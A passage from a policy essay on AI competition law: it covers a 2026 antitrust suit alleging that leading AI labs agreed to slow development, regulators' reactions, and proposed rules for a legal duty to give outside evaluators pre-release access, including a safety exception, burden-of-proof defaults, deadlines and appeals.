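Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court in California. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's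 *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. American antitrust law allows competitors to hold the same opinion, and public replies to an essay may show no more than that. Coordinated release dates would be much stronger evidence. The plaintiffs object to the companies coordinating privately without an exemption, not to their asking the government for an exemption or regulation.

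Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and, in the essay, asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Earlier in the year, before the essay appeared, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

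Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established firms cooperate. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

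Two developers can tell each other about a new jailbreak, so that both can fix it, without competing any less. But if they agree to delay their next models by six months, customers wait six months longer for better products, and neither developer needs to fear that the other will overtake it during the delay.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the replies without names or a count. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself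 was the danger. A developer that defends a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI unsafe would face much the same problem.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed joint project. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

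A legal access duty avoids much of this dispute because a law can require every leading developer to give evaluators a minimum period of access before release, without the developers agreeing on anything among themselves. In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation that includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. He adds that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends steps like his evaluator programme, so the government's hostility to an exemption has not extended to evaluators.

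A uniform duty could still raise rivals' costs, as Salop and Scheffman found with product standards. An evaluation that costs $5 million is trivial for Google but could ruin a start-up. Applying the duty only to the most capable models, and funding evaluators from a revenue-based levy, would reduce the problem. The law should also forbid evaluators who work at several developers from passing on release dates or prices, because this could help competitors coordinate, even unintentionally.

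### Designing a safety exception

Every access duty needs a safety exception that lets the developer refuse when access would be dangerous. If the exception is too broad, developers can use it to refuse anyone, but if it is too narrow, they may have to give a dangerous capability to someone who will misuse it.

The developer knows the most about its model but shouldn't have the final decision on access, because it may be hiding a fault or protecting a product. An outsider seeking access is no more neutral. Courts are independent but slow, and few judges could assess a claim about a model's activations. A specialist regulator seems the best choice, provided it has its own technical staff and secure computers. It could certify evaluators in advance, as Britain's rail regulator certifies train companies, so that each dispute would be only about the specific model or material. But a regulator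 that works closely with a few large developers may come to share their views.

The burden of proof should depend on how many good evaluators already have access. In the worked example, the first evaluator is worth admitting if the chance of a leak is below 6.7% (20/300), but for the ninth the limit is only 1.1%. A developer that has admitted nobody should therefore have to prove that access is dangerous. Once several good evaluators have access, a new applicant could reasonably have to show what it would add and how it would protect secrets.

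The table sets out one possible set of starting rules.

| Request | Who has to prove the case | What happens during a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| First few evaluators of a model | Developer | Testing goes ahead at a secure site, without the disputed material |
| Further evaluators | Evaluator | The evaluator waits |
| Safety tool that uses the same signals as the developer's own | Developer | The tool stays connected unless it poses an immediate danger |
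| Deployer of a model on general sale | Developer | Existing customers keep their service unless there is evidence of misuse |
| Deployer of a restricted model | Deployer | The refusal stands |

Emergency suspensions could follow Part 68's disconnection procedure, with the developer giving its reasons within a day or two. If the reasons are too sensitive to publish, the regulator could see them in full and give the outsider a summary. The developer should also have to propose a safer form of access, as platforms must under the Digital Services Act.

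Regulators have to settle access disputes while the model still matters. Mythos Preview was off general sale for about nine weeks before Anthropic released a model of the same class. If the regulator took 15 days to decide and the evaluator then had 20 business days to test, the process would take about six weeks. The European Commission took eight months to issue its WhatsApp order, which would have been too slow for Mythos Preview.

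Restrictions should expire as well. A capability may be dangerous because nobody else has it, but become much less so once criminals can download an equivalent. A refusal of access could lapse after 90 days unless the developer renewed it with current evidence. The regulator could grant several renewals for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because time alone would not reduce that danger.

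Both sides should be able to appeal to a court, but the regulator's decision should usually apply in the meantime, or a developer could win by delaying. An order to hand over weights or publish a jailbreak should instead be suspended until the appeal is decided, because a court can't undo a leak. The regulator should also publish how many refusals it received, upheld and overturned, so that outsiders could see within a year or two whether the duty had become as useless as the American rail-switching rules.
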